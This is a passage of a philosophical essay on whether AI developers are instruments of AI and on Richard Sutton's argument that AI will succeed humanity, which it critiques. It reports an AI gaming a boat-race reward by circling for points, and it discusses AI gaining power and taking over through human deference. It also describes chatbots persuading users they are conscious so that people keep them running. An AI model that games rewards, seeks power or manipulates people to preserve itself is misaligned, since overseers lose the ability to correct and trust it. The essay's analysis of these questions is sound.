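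The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan reused the comparison almost a century later. In *Understanding Media*, McLuhan (1964) wrote that people become "the sex organs of the machine world", as bees are of the plant world, and that the machine world gives them wealth in return. This exchange fits the bee much better than the sex organ, which is part of a body and has no interests of its own. A bee is a separate animal that goes elsewhere if a flower stops producing nectar. Similarly, if machines spread because they make people richer, people are choosing which machines spread, and they would stop spreading a machine that no longer made them richer.

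McLuhan has a darker account of why people might not leave. In the chapter *The Gadget Lover*, he retells the myth of Narcissus, who mistook his reflection for another person. The image numbed him until he became its "servomechanism", a device that adjusts itself to follow something else. A person who checks her phone whenever it buzzes has adjusted to it in the same way. The phone's makers may well have intended that, in which case she is partly their instrument in the strict sense.

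### Hegel's cunning of reason

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argues in *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, a book based on his lectures from the 1820s, that Reason governs the world and that history is the process by which Spirit becomes conscious of its own freedom. In his view, this aim is only a possibility until people act, and they mostly act from needs, passions and private interests. He therefore calls those interests "the instruments and means of the World-Spirit".

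Julius Caesar, for example, fought to protect his position and honor from his rivals. By winning he gave Rome one-man rule, which Hegel considered a necessary step for Rome and the world. Hegel called this the cunning of reason, meaning that reason uses people's passions for its own ends while the people themselves suffer the harm. Caesar's enemies murdered him, and Napoleon was exiled to St. Helena. Once such men have achieved their aim, Hegel wrote, they fall away "like empty hulls from the kernel". This is close to what Musk means by a bootloader.

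Hegel compares the process to building a house. Builders use fire to melt iron, wind to blow the fire and water to turn the wheels, and the finished house keeps out the wind and rain. A house has builders who want it, and Hegel gave history an equivalent by identifying its final aim with God's purpose. A reader who shares his theology can therefore call Caesar an instrument in the strict sense. For other readers, Caesar had a large effect that he had not planned. Such effects are ordinary. In another of Hegel's examples, a man sets fire to an enemy's house out of revenge, and the flames spread to the neighbors' houses. He has caused far more than he intended, but he is not the fire's instrument. Caesar isn't a functional instrument either, because Hegel describes no population of histories for selection to act on.

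Hegel's cunning of reason fits the builders of AI less well than it fits Caesar. It describes people who do not know what they are bringing about, whereas AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. The idea would fit better if they succeeded and then lost power to their systems, an outcome most of them do not want.

Hegel also refused to treat people as mere means. He argued that they share in the aim that history achieves through them and that, unlike animals, they can tell good from evil and are responsible for choosing between them.

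### Did wheat domesticate people?

Wheat is a better example of functional instrumentality because something did select it. Ten thousand years ago it was a wild grass confined to part of the Middle East. It now covers about 870,000 square miles, almost ten times the area of Britain. *The Invention of Farming* quotes Yuval Noah Harari's argument in *Sapiens* that wheat achieved this by "manipulating Homo sapiens to its advantage", and that it domesticated us rather than the other way round. People cleared stones for it, weeded, carried water and guarded the fields, and their backs and knees suffered.

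When wild wheat ripens, its ears shatter and scatter their grain. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the grain attached, so people who cut ripe ears would have brought home a disproportionate share of grain from these plants. If they sowed part of the harvest, the next field contained more plants with the mutation. Over many generations, wheat lost its ability to spread its own seed and came to depend on farmers. None of this required a plan, and *Unconscious selection drove seed enlargement in vegetable crops* reports wide agreement that at least some domestication traits evolved without foresight by early farmers. The farmers intended to feed themselves, and perhaps to have more food the next year, but not to create a new kind of plant.

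According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, richer evidence from recent decades suggests that people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticated forms appeared, and that these forms took thousands more to become established. Archaeologists had previously thought that people transformed cereals quickly by selecting for convenient traits. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) find that opinion is moving toward models of slow, unconscious domestication. They also object to the phrase "they domesticated that crop" because it makes the process sound deliberate, unlike "that crop evolved domestication traits".

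Harari reverses the usual account and says that wheat domesticated people, though "domesticated" still sounds deliberate. Whether his claim is true depends partly on what "domesticate" means, which scholars still dispute. The biologist Michael Purugganan's definition requires one organism to protect, supply and control another, and then to eat it or extract resources from it. Some ants do this to fungi, but wheat does not do it to people. The ecologist Charles Clement denies that control is necessary, and without that requirement Harari's claim is closer to being true.

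Scholars also dispute who benefited. *Sheep and wheat domestication in southwest Asia* describes a symbiosis that raised the evolutionary fitness of every species involved, including humans. But a population can gain in fitness while its members live worse. Harari thinks the average farmer worked harder and ate worse than the average forager. Spengler and colleagues say that Marshall Sahlins, the anthropologist who popularized the idea of the affluent forager, exaggerated his data. Farmers would be functional instruments of wheat whether or not farming made their lives worse, because the way people harvested and sowed wheat helped produce its domesticated traits.

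Early farmers could not have known where cultivation would lead, and no single generation saw much change. AI developers can see large changes within a few years and argue about them in public, so they are much better placed to stop than the farmers were.

### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett gave the weaker sense of "instrument" a more exact basis. He used the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a trait even if no one has ever had it in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest so that it gets all the food its foster parents bring. The chick doesn't know this reason, and natural selection involves no understanding. The reason existed for millions of years before a naturalist worked it out. Similarly, there was a reason for burdock's hooks long before anyone understood it.

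Dennett extended the idea to culture and joked that a scholar is just a library's way of making another library. Butler had similarly joked in the 1870s that a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg. Both jokes work because they describe cycles, and we can start describing a cycle at any point. An egg is equally a hen's way of making another hen. So being able to describe engineers as AI's way of making more AI proves little.

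A free-floating rationale also depends on past effects. Cuckoos push out eggs because doing so helped earlier cuckoos. Current AI products have a similar history, because a model that pleases customers brings in money for a similar successor. A model's friendly tone may exist partly because friendliness kept people using earlier models. If so, its users are functional instruments of that product line. But if superintelligence does not exist yet, it has had no effects, and none of its features can explain why anyone works on it today. People's own hopes and fears about it can explain that work. The functional sense therefore applies to AI products and the companies that sell them, but cannot apply to a future machine that is supposed to be bringing itself into existence through us.

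### The researcher and her post

Suppose a researcher joins an AI company because her father has Parkinson's disease and she thinks AI will speed up the search for a treatment. Someone who accepts the instrument claim might say her real role is to serve a process that keeps AI companies staffed with people who believe in AI.

Both explanations can be true, because they answer different questions. Biologists are used to this. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started migrating south one August night. One answer is that the days had grown shorter and a cold front had arrived. Another is that warblers that stayed for the winter starved, while those that left survived and passed on the tendency to leave when the days shorten and the air turns cold.

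The philosopher Elliott Sober described a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not why any particular child does, since she learned to read before she applied.

The same kind of filter could fill an AI company with enthusiasts without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally able graduates are enthusiastic about building advanced AI and 900 have doubts. Half of the enthusiasts and 5% of the doubters join the industry, which gives it 50 enthusiasts and 45 doubters. Over the next five years, a fifth of the enthusiasts and 60% of the doubters leave, so 40 enthusiasts and 18 doubters remain. Enthusiasts now make up 69% of the staff, up from 10% of the original graduates.

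The researcher's reasons still determine what she does. If a study convinces her that the work is too dangerous, she resigns. Because of the filter, her replacement is likely to be someone the study did not convince. So it may be true both that she acted freely and for her father's sake, and that an enthusiast would have held the post whatever she did.

Sober's example is less reassuring when selection is repeated. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that repeated selection changes which variants arise. If parents notice whom the school admits and hire tutors, the admission rule becomes part of why their children can read. Likewise, universities may redesign their courses to suit AI companies, and the next applicants will have reasons that earlier hiring helped to produce.

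### When pay shapes the reasons

Suppose the researcher had no strong views when she joined. The company pays her five times what a university would, her colleagues admire people who produce more capable models, and she learns in training to treat every danger as an engineering problem. After three years, she sincerely believes that building AI quickly is the best thing she can do for the world. It is less clear than before that her decision to stay is her own.

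A person's reason for acting can be their own even if it came from someone or something else. A nurse may care about the sick because her parents taught her to, and we don't usually conclude that her parents are acting through her. Some philosophers argue that people are never the true authors of their choices, because a reason that comes from upbringing is no more under our control than one a scientist has secretly implanted. But that argument applies equally to everyone, including people who campaign against AI, so it gives no special reason to call AI developers instruments.

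John Christman proposed, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not reject it after learning how she acquired it. The nurse would probably pass this test, but the researcher might not if she found that her salary had shaped her views. However, thorough training might teach a person to approve of the training, so Christman also required that the process not damage her ability to reflect on it.

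Another test of whether someone is an instrument is whether she still responds to evidence. Pay is a good reason to take a job, and someone who says she builds AI for the money makes that decision herself. But her salary is not evidence about whether the AI is safe. If doubling it would lower her estimate of the danger, and nothing she learned about the system would raise it, then her pay is determining an estimate that her judgment should determine. Most real cases are less extreme, and the person may be the last to notice that pay has influenced her. It would help to know whether employees' estimates of the danger rise after they leave and sell their shares, though leaving can also change what they read and whom they talk to.

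Whether employees are instruments in the strict sense also depends on the source of these pressures. If executives set pay and training to quiet doubts, employees are their instruments, like the tourist with the suitcase. If the pressures arose because companies with confident staff did better, nobody is using the employees, though their judgment may be just as poor.

### Grown more than made

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, says he is "wired for skepticism" but that ten years of seeing new abilities emerge from more computing power wore him down. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (October 2025), a speech he gave in Berkeley, Clark recalled walking around OpenAI's early office with Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and feeling that the path to transformative AI "was laid out ahead of us".

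That is a response to evidence, as authorship requires, although the evidence is about what AI can do, not whether to build it. It also doesn't imply that anyone had to follow the path. Clark expects progress to continue "as long as we give it the resources it needs", which depends on people deciding to spend the money. He put the leading companies' spending on training infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars in 2025, with hundreds of billions to come in 2026.

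Clark also says that AI is "more akin to something grown than something made". A language model can learn to translate French without any developer writing rules for it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to improve its predictions of text, and the ability to translate appears because it helps with prediction. Developers find out how well the model translates by testing it.

Even when developers write the goal themselves, they may not foresee what behavior it will produce. In 2016 Clark and Amodei described an AI system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The system learned a strategy its developers had not chosen. It never finished the race, but kept circling to hit the same high-scoring target, crashing into walls and catching fire as it went.

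Yet Clark calls AI a creature "of our own creation" and says he feels a lot of responsibility for his and his company's part in it. Whether this is consistent with what he says about growth depends on what kind of creation he means.

The programmers of early chess computers decided how many points a bishop was worth, just as an author chooses every word of her book. Developers of language models also write the training code, the rewards and sometimes a long description of the character they want the model to have. But training on this description changes the model's parameters until its behavior resembles the description, perhaps imperfectly, rather than storing it in the model as a set of rules.

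Much of what a model can do also comes from the people who wrote its training text. A poet who published a sonnet in 1990 was not thinking about AI. She is a better candidate for being called an instrument than any developer, because a company used her work for its own purpose, which she knew nothing about.

Breeding is a closer comparison. Darwin distinguished breeders who aim at a particular result from people who simply keep their best animals and, without planning to, improve the breed over time. AI developers aim at results, like the first group, but they don't design the inner workings of what they produce, and neither does either group of breeders. Training is more direct than breeding in one way, because the algorithm calculates which way to change every number in the model, while a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear.

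Parents also start a process that they do not design, and Sutton wants us to think of AIs as our offspring. But parents, unlike AI developers, do not choose a child's goals in advance, or test thousands of versions and keep the one that sells. They also can't restore last week's copy of a child who has learned something they dislike. The comparison may fit better if AI systems turn out to have their own interests, and it would then count against treating them as products.

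The word "discovery" describes the method of building AI better than it describes a particular model. Researchers found that larger networks trained on more data become more capable in fairly regular ways, which would have been true even if nobody had looked. Since others could have found the same thing, it is natural to speak of researchers following a path. A particular model, however, did not exist to be found before it was trained. Two training runs with different random starting numbers produce different models, and different choices of training text and reward can produce very different behavior.

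Developers create their models roughly as breeders create breeds, through a mix of authorship and discovery. The fact that a model grew does not mean that something other than people made it.

### Creators who are also instruments

Pope Julius II used Michelangelo to get the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel painted. Michelangelo was the pope's instrument, but he was also the creator of the paintings, because the pope left most of the decisions to him. A clerk who types a letter that her employer dictates is an instrument but not the letter's author. Even in the strict sense, a person can be both an instrument and a creator, unless whoever is using them has made the creative decisions.

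| "Creator" means someone who | "Instrument" means someone who | Can one person be both? |
|---|---|---|
| brings a thing about by her own choices | works toward another person's ends | Yes, like Michelangelo |
| brings a thing about by her own choices | helps something spread that has features suited to getting her help | Yes, like an engineer who enjoys using AI products and improves them |
| decides what the thing is for | carries out a purpose that someone else has chosen | No, if it is the same purpose |
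| is the only person who could have made the thing | does a job that others would do in her place | No |

A developer can create something even if others would have done it in her place. Bell made a telephone although Gray was working on one too. The last row explains much of the appeal of the instrument claim, because it is easy to mistake being replaceable for not having really created anything.

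Developers' role in creating AI may change. Clark said in 2025 that within a few years AI had gone from being useless for AI development to improving "bits of the next AI". If AI systems come to choose the designs, data and rewards for their successors, the people who started the process will still have helped cause the result but will have decided much less about it.

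## The argument that AI will succeed humanity

AI systems might one day design their own successors without holding power over anyone. Anyone who expects them to take humanity's place as well needs an argument that links intelligence to power. Richard Sutton gave one in his 2025 interview with Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
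2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that there will be a succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". He said the premises seem "clear and sure to happen" and that succession is inevitable but could turn out well or badly. Patel accepted the whole argument but still wanted to influence which kind of succession people get.

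### Will people stay divided?

Humanity has no common authority today, but Sutton's argument requires that none emerge before superintelligence arrives, and by his own estimate its arrival could take a while. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities) at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

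The premise also overstates how much agreement people would need. To stop superintelligence, the people who could build it would only have to agree not to, even if they disagreed about how to run the world. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though AI may be much harder to restrict than refrigerants.

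Sutton could reply that such an agreement has to last. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 63% chance of collapsing within a century. But the present lack of an authority may not last either. If the leading states have a 1% chance each year of creating an effective one, they also have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. Much then depends on whether they create it before someone builds superintelligence.

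Sutton also hopes that no such authority appears. According to BetaKit, he said in a 2025 speech that calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals resemble the central control of people, and that fear drives both. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, although he admits that humans often "suck" at cooperating. He may be right about the dangers of central control, but he can hardly campaign against such an authority while treating its absence as beyond anyone's influence.

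### Reaching the human level

Sutton's claim that researchers will figure out how intelligence works is stronger than his argument requires. Developers could build superintelligence without understanding it, much as they built today's language models. AI could then still succeed humanity, but Sutton could no longer welcome this as a move to minds that people understand.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that anyone can extrapolate intelligence from animals to people to superintelligence as if it were a single quantity. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that AI models' abilities have tended to rise together. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor accounts for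 about 80% of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks from grammar to software engineering.

Alexander also recalls a dispute from 2022. GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another, and Pinker doubted that larger models would get much smarter. GPT-4 solved such problems easily. Alexander writes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

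Past improvement does not guarantee further improvement. Alexander grants that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good reason to expect it to stop just below the human level. Chess programs, for instance, passed the best human players and kept improving. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. A superintelligent biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, so extra intelligence may bring slower gains in biology than in mathematics.

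Recent measurements show very fast progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's model of that name. METR, which tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

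ARC-AGI-3 tests AI on unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working information. Astra was therefore either still well below people on this test or level with them, depending on which setup counts.

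### AI that does AI research

AI could surpass human ability sooner if it did more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, but OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

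These are the companies' measurements of their own products. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a small independent check, in which AI agents were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general limit, but they suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at reaching conclusions experts would accept.

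If AI were already greatly speeding up AI research, we might expect capabilities to rise faster and faster. On Epoch's index, the leading score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so progress has been fast but roughly steady. Ramez Naam also interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). A defender of rapid acceleration can answer that Claude's share of the work rose only this year, so its effects may not have reached finished models yet.

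Sutton does not need acceleration, because his argument sets no date. Steady improvement would be enough if it went on for long enough.

Forecasters disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median of 2050 from experts and 2047 from people with outstanding forecasting records. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the institute's panel gave a median probability of 80%.

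Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute uses a demanding one, counting AI as AGI only if it outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that "AGI" has no single agreed meaning, so people can use overlapping evidence to claim either that it has arrived or that it is decades away.

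If researchers reach human-level AI, Sutton's claim that they will not stop there is plausible, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time an AI matched people at its weakest skill, it would be far ahead of them at others. But whether researchers continue depends on what they, their funders and their governments choose.

### Does intelligence bring power?

The best support for Sutton's last premise is the comparison between humans and other animals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans and their livestock make up about 96% of the weight of all mammals. Chimpanzees are much stronger than humans, but they live only where people leave them habitat.

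Intelligence took a long time to have this effect, however. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people were scarce. People in the Ice Age had roughly the same brains as people today but very little power. Humans came to dominate the land only after they had developed tools, crops and large societies.

In human societies, the cleverest people often do not rule. In June 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, urged the US government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. The politicians who controlled the weapon understood it less well than the scientists did.

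Ancient Rome shows how much legal standing can matter. Wealthy Romans owned educated Greek slaves who taught their children, treated their illnesses and managed their businesses. A slave might run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, but his master legally owned the fund. Under the emperor Claudius, former slaves such as Narcissus and Pallas ran much of the administration and became enormously rich. Besides ability, they needed a law that let them own property and an emperor who trusted them.

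AI systems today are closer to the slave than to the freedman. If an AI system earns a billion dollars, the money belongs to the people or company that owns the system. AI systems could gain resources of their own only if people changed the law or the systems took control without legal permission.

AIs could also gain control without owning anything. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund review every investment that an AI recommends. At first they reject one in ten. After five years of good returns they reject none, and no trustee can still explain the portfolio. The trustees still have legal power, but the AI decides where the money goes. If dismissing the AI would ruin the fund, the trustees would have little power left.

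Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (November 2026) applies the same process to medicine. If robot surgeons always did better, letting a person operate might come to seem unethical, and people could apply the same reasoning to one field after another. The post accepts that individuals may hand particular decisions to machines, but objects to a small group of technologists permanently making that choice for everyone. It also cites an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, the company's head, replied that he does not believe people should surrender their free will to AI and that democratic processes should govern the technology.

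An intelligent system also needs a reason to seek power. The chess program Stockfish plays far better than any person but has never tried to acquire anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, dismiss the question of whether Stockfish really "wants" to win as a matter of definition. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what we should expect an AI to do.

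Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens during a game, since we can predict that Stockfish will choose strong moves whether or not it feels anything. But Stockfish's goal covers only the chessboard, and it does nothing to stop anyone from switching it off afterwards. An AI that pursued a goal across the whole world for years would usually benefit from more money, computing power and protection, whatever the goal was. Sutton's premise is much more convincing for AI systems with broad, lasting goals than for AI in general. Developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents that work on long tasks, but they can still choose how broad and lasting those agents' goals are.

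Sutton himself told Patel that very intelligent systems would face an obstacle. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn different subjects, then add their knowledge to its own. But that knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and Sutton warned that you could "lose your mind this way". A cautious AI might therefore grow more slowly than its computing power would allow. This would limit any single AI more than it would limit AI systems as a group.

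Intelligence can also bring power without extermination. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion between Sutton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who said history holds "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This claim is doubtful if it includes animals, since people have wiped out many species, often unintentionally. It is more defensible as a warning against treating superior intelligence as a right to rule. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas that people should look for ways to avoid dominance.

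### Do the premises prove the conclusion?

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Agents can keep gaining power without ever holding most of it. Suppose AI systems control 10% of the world's wealth, gain 10 percentage points over the next decade, and then gain half as much each decade as in the one before. Their share would always grow but never reach 30%.

The premises also describe what people *will* do, so they cannot show that succession is inevitable for humanity as a group. If researchers go on to build superintelligence because nobody stops them, it does not follow that nobody could have. People's current disagreement shows at most that they are unlikely to try to stop them.

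Small doubts about each premise also add up. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. Someone would need to be nearly 99% confident in each to be 95% confident in all four. Sutton may be that confident, but the evidence, particularly about intelligence and power, does not justify that confidence.

The words "or augmented humans" make the conclusion easier to defend. If someone who asks a chatbot for advice counts as augmented, the conclusion is nearly certain, and no one has to lose anything for it to be true. It is a much bolder claim if only people who have joined their brains to computers count. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default, since we have never merged with our swords, cars or laptops, even where surgery might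 have allowed it.

His best evidence comes from chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, augmented people would have the advantage only briefly, and AI would eventually be the successor. But people with implants could still hold power if the law favored them, as less able people have often ruled more able ones.

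### Replacement, heir or continuation

"Successor" can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

| "Successor" means | An everyday example | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement | A company that takes over a bankrupt rival's customers | AI will hold the power that people now hold |
| An heir | A daughter who inherits her parents' farm | People owe AI a share of the future, or freely choose to give it one |
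| A continuation | The same woman at twenty and at sixty | Something that matters about us survives in AI |

Sutton's four premises concern only whether AI will replace humanity, and they would be just as true of machines hostile to us. When he encourages people to see AIs as their offspring, he treats the AIs as heirs, which requires a separate argument.

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined the last two meanings. In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he calls future machines our progeny and "mind children", and then "ourselves in more potent form". But children are different people from their parents, and a father still dies even if he is proud of the daughter who outlives him.

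In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described how a machine might really continue a person. A robot surgeon would scan a patient's brain one layer at a time, simulate each layer on a computer, and remove the original once the simulation behaved the same way. At the end, the patient's mind would be running on a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have survived or merely been copied. Even if she survived, that would not show that an AI that never began as anyone's brain also continues a person. Moravec expected people to benefit from their mind children's work for a time and then fade away like aged parents, so from the human point of view the machines would still replace people.

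Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, makes a more direct case for treating AIs as heirs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argues that even AIs that do not share our preferences will probably be conscious, and will share many of our moral concepts because they learned from human writing. He would bring them into the legal system and give them some control of the future, as he would with human children.

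But sharing someone's concepts is different from sharing their aims. A swindler needs to understand honesty as well as his victim does, but he doesn't aim to be honest. AIs could also multiply much faster than children, which weakens the comparison between them. A child takes about eighteen years to grow up and then gets one vote, whereas a company could copy an AI a million times in an afternoon. If every copy had a vote, AIs could soon go from having "some control" to having nearly all of it.

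Even if people regarded AIs as kin, they could still have reason to oppose being succeeded by them. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they expected it to be Nazis. Sutton answered partly by questioning how much control people have now, since most do not decide who controls nuclear weapons or even their own governments. His answer weakens any claim that succession would take power equally from everyone, but people with little influence over their government can still reasonably object to having even less.

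### Page's charge of speciesism

The best-known argument about AI succeeding humanity took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. According to a report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was a guest, describes it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017).

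Musk made a more serious claim in 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). He also testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's charge. This account supports Musk's description of OpenAI as a charity founded to oppose Google, which is a reason for some caution. Musk lost the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not establish whether he remembered the conversation accurately.

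Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Someone who would torture a conscious robot for fun because it is not human could be accused of speciesism, but someone who does not want robots to kill her could not, because she could object to human attackers in the same way.

Alexander illustrates this with a scenario in which scientists intercept messages showing that a fleet of advanced aliens plans to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens may well be conscious and have hopes of their own, but Alexander expects that even Page would want to stop them. He also thinks it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for opposing extermination by English colonists. In his view, the basic rights to life, liberty and property come before any question of which side is more advanced.

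### Should people welcome a successor?

According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the view that silicon minds are worth as much as biological ones often comes with a version of "might makes right". Winning does not show that the winner deserved to win, though Sutton's premise about power may tempt people to think it does. Sutton gives other reasons for approving of succession. He told Patel that humanity has not had a very good track record and that the present situation is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Rifat reports that Sutton thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and that some might be more like citizens than tools, though he excludes systems such as self-driving cars.

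These reasons support a weaker conclusion than succession. If powerful AIs have interests, people may have to give them rights, but this does not require letting them rule, just as freeing slaves does not require making them rulers. Humanity's poor record is a reason to look for something better, but AI meets that standard only if it behaves better than humans have.

Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". That is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and they can't refuse succession if it will come whatever they choose. They might still accept it willingly, as some people accept old age, or have a say in its terms. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that "we should not resist" succession even though AI may displace us. If he means that people should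 give up their chance to refuse, this contradicts his view that the change should be voluntary.

Alexander approves of some successions and not others. He tells two stories that end with AI in charge. In one, AIs and people live together for a while, some merge, and their descendants settle the galaxy and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He would want to know whether the AIs were conscious, were separate individuals, and cared about art and philosophy. Even if they met these conditions, he would be most willing to accept them if they did not take over by force. He does not expect such AIs to appear by default.

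Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls an AI that meets some such standard a "worthy successor". *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences for people who would want such an AI to take our place. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI could remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

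The argument then depends on what counts as worthy. Faggella has described the intelligence he has in mind as standing above man "as man is above rodents". A cruel or empty mind could have that much ability as easily as a good one. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave "worthy successor" a different meaning on Faggella's own show, The Trajectory. His worthy successor is a continuation of our civilization, grown wiser with the help of AI tools. Carson could accept that kind of successor without changing his mind about AI.

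Someone who likes the idea of wiser beings may still want them to live alongside people. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession* compares the choice to improving forests. The reader would be delighted if a magnificent new kind of forest existed somewhere, and would give up many poorer forests for it, but would not replace every forest on Earth, because variety is also valuable. People could likewise create new minds without giving them everything.

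The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Sutton's interview, agrees with him that futures dominated by AI could be good or bad and that people should choose carefully among them. But he does not accept that such a future is the only option, or that people will always fail to coordinate. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a similar complaint from James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, that once people accept AGI as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it. Sutton wants people to think about the future, but his argument can have the same effect because it focuses on how they should feel about succession rather than whether to allow it.

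### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI should replace humanity. Most AI developers have heard the argument that people might lose control of much more intelligent machines, yet they keep making the machines more capable. They also want to think of themselves as good. They can relieve this tension by deciding that the danger is small, or that it is better for careful people to build AI first. A few go further and decide that replacing humanity would itself be heroic. Kulveit thinks grief about becoming obsolete, the wish to be on the winning side, and a habit of equating technology with progress make the idea more attractive.

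He adds that AI systems can spread the idea too. A chatbot that persuades its users it is conscious may win their loyalty, and they may then defend its rights and help keep it running.

None of this shows that the idea is false, since a comforting belief can be true. Kulveit says he is explaining why the idea spreads, although he also considers it false and dangerous. Its opponents also have a motive to reject it, because most people would like to believe that humans will always matter.

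If his explanation is right, the pressure to believe should be strongest among people close to the development of AGI. A survey could compare AI developers with similar engineers in other industries, but a difference would be weak evidence, because AI companies may attract people who already hold the belief. A better test would be to survey the same people before they join an AI company and again several years later.

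Kulveit's direct arguments against succession do not depend on this explanation. He accuses supporters of succession of switching between two claims. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and might even be desirable. The bold claim is that the forms likely to arise if nobody prevents them are good. People who hear a good argument for the modest claim may come away believing the bold one.

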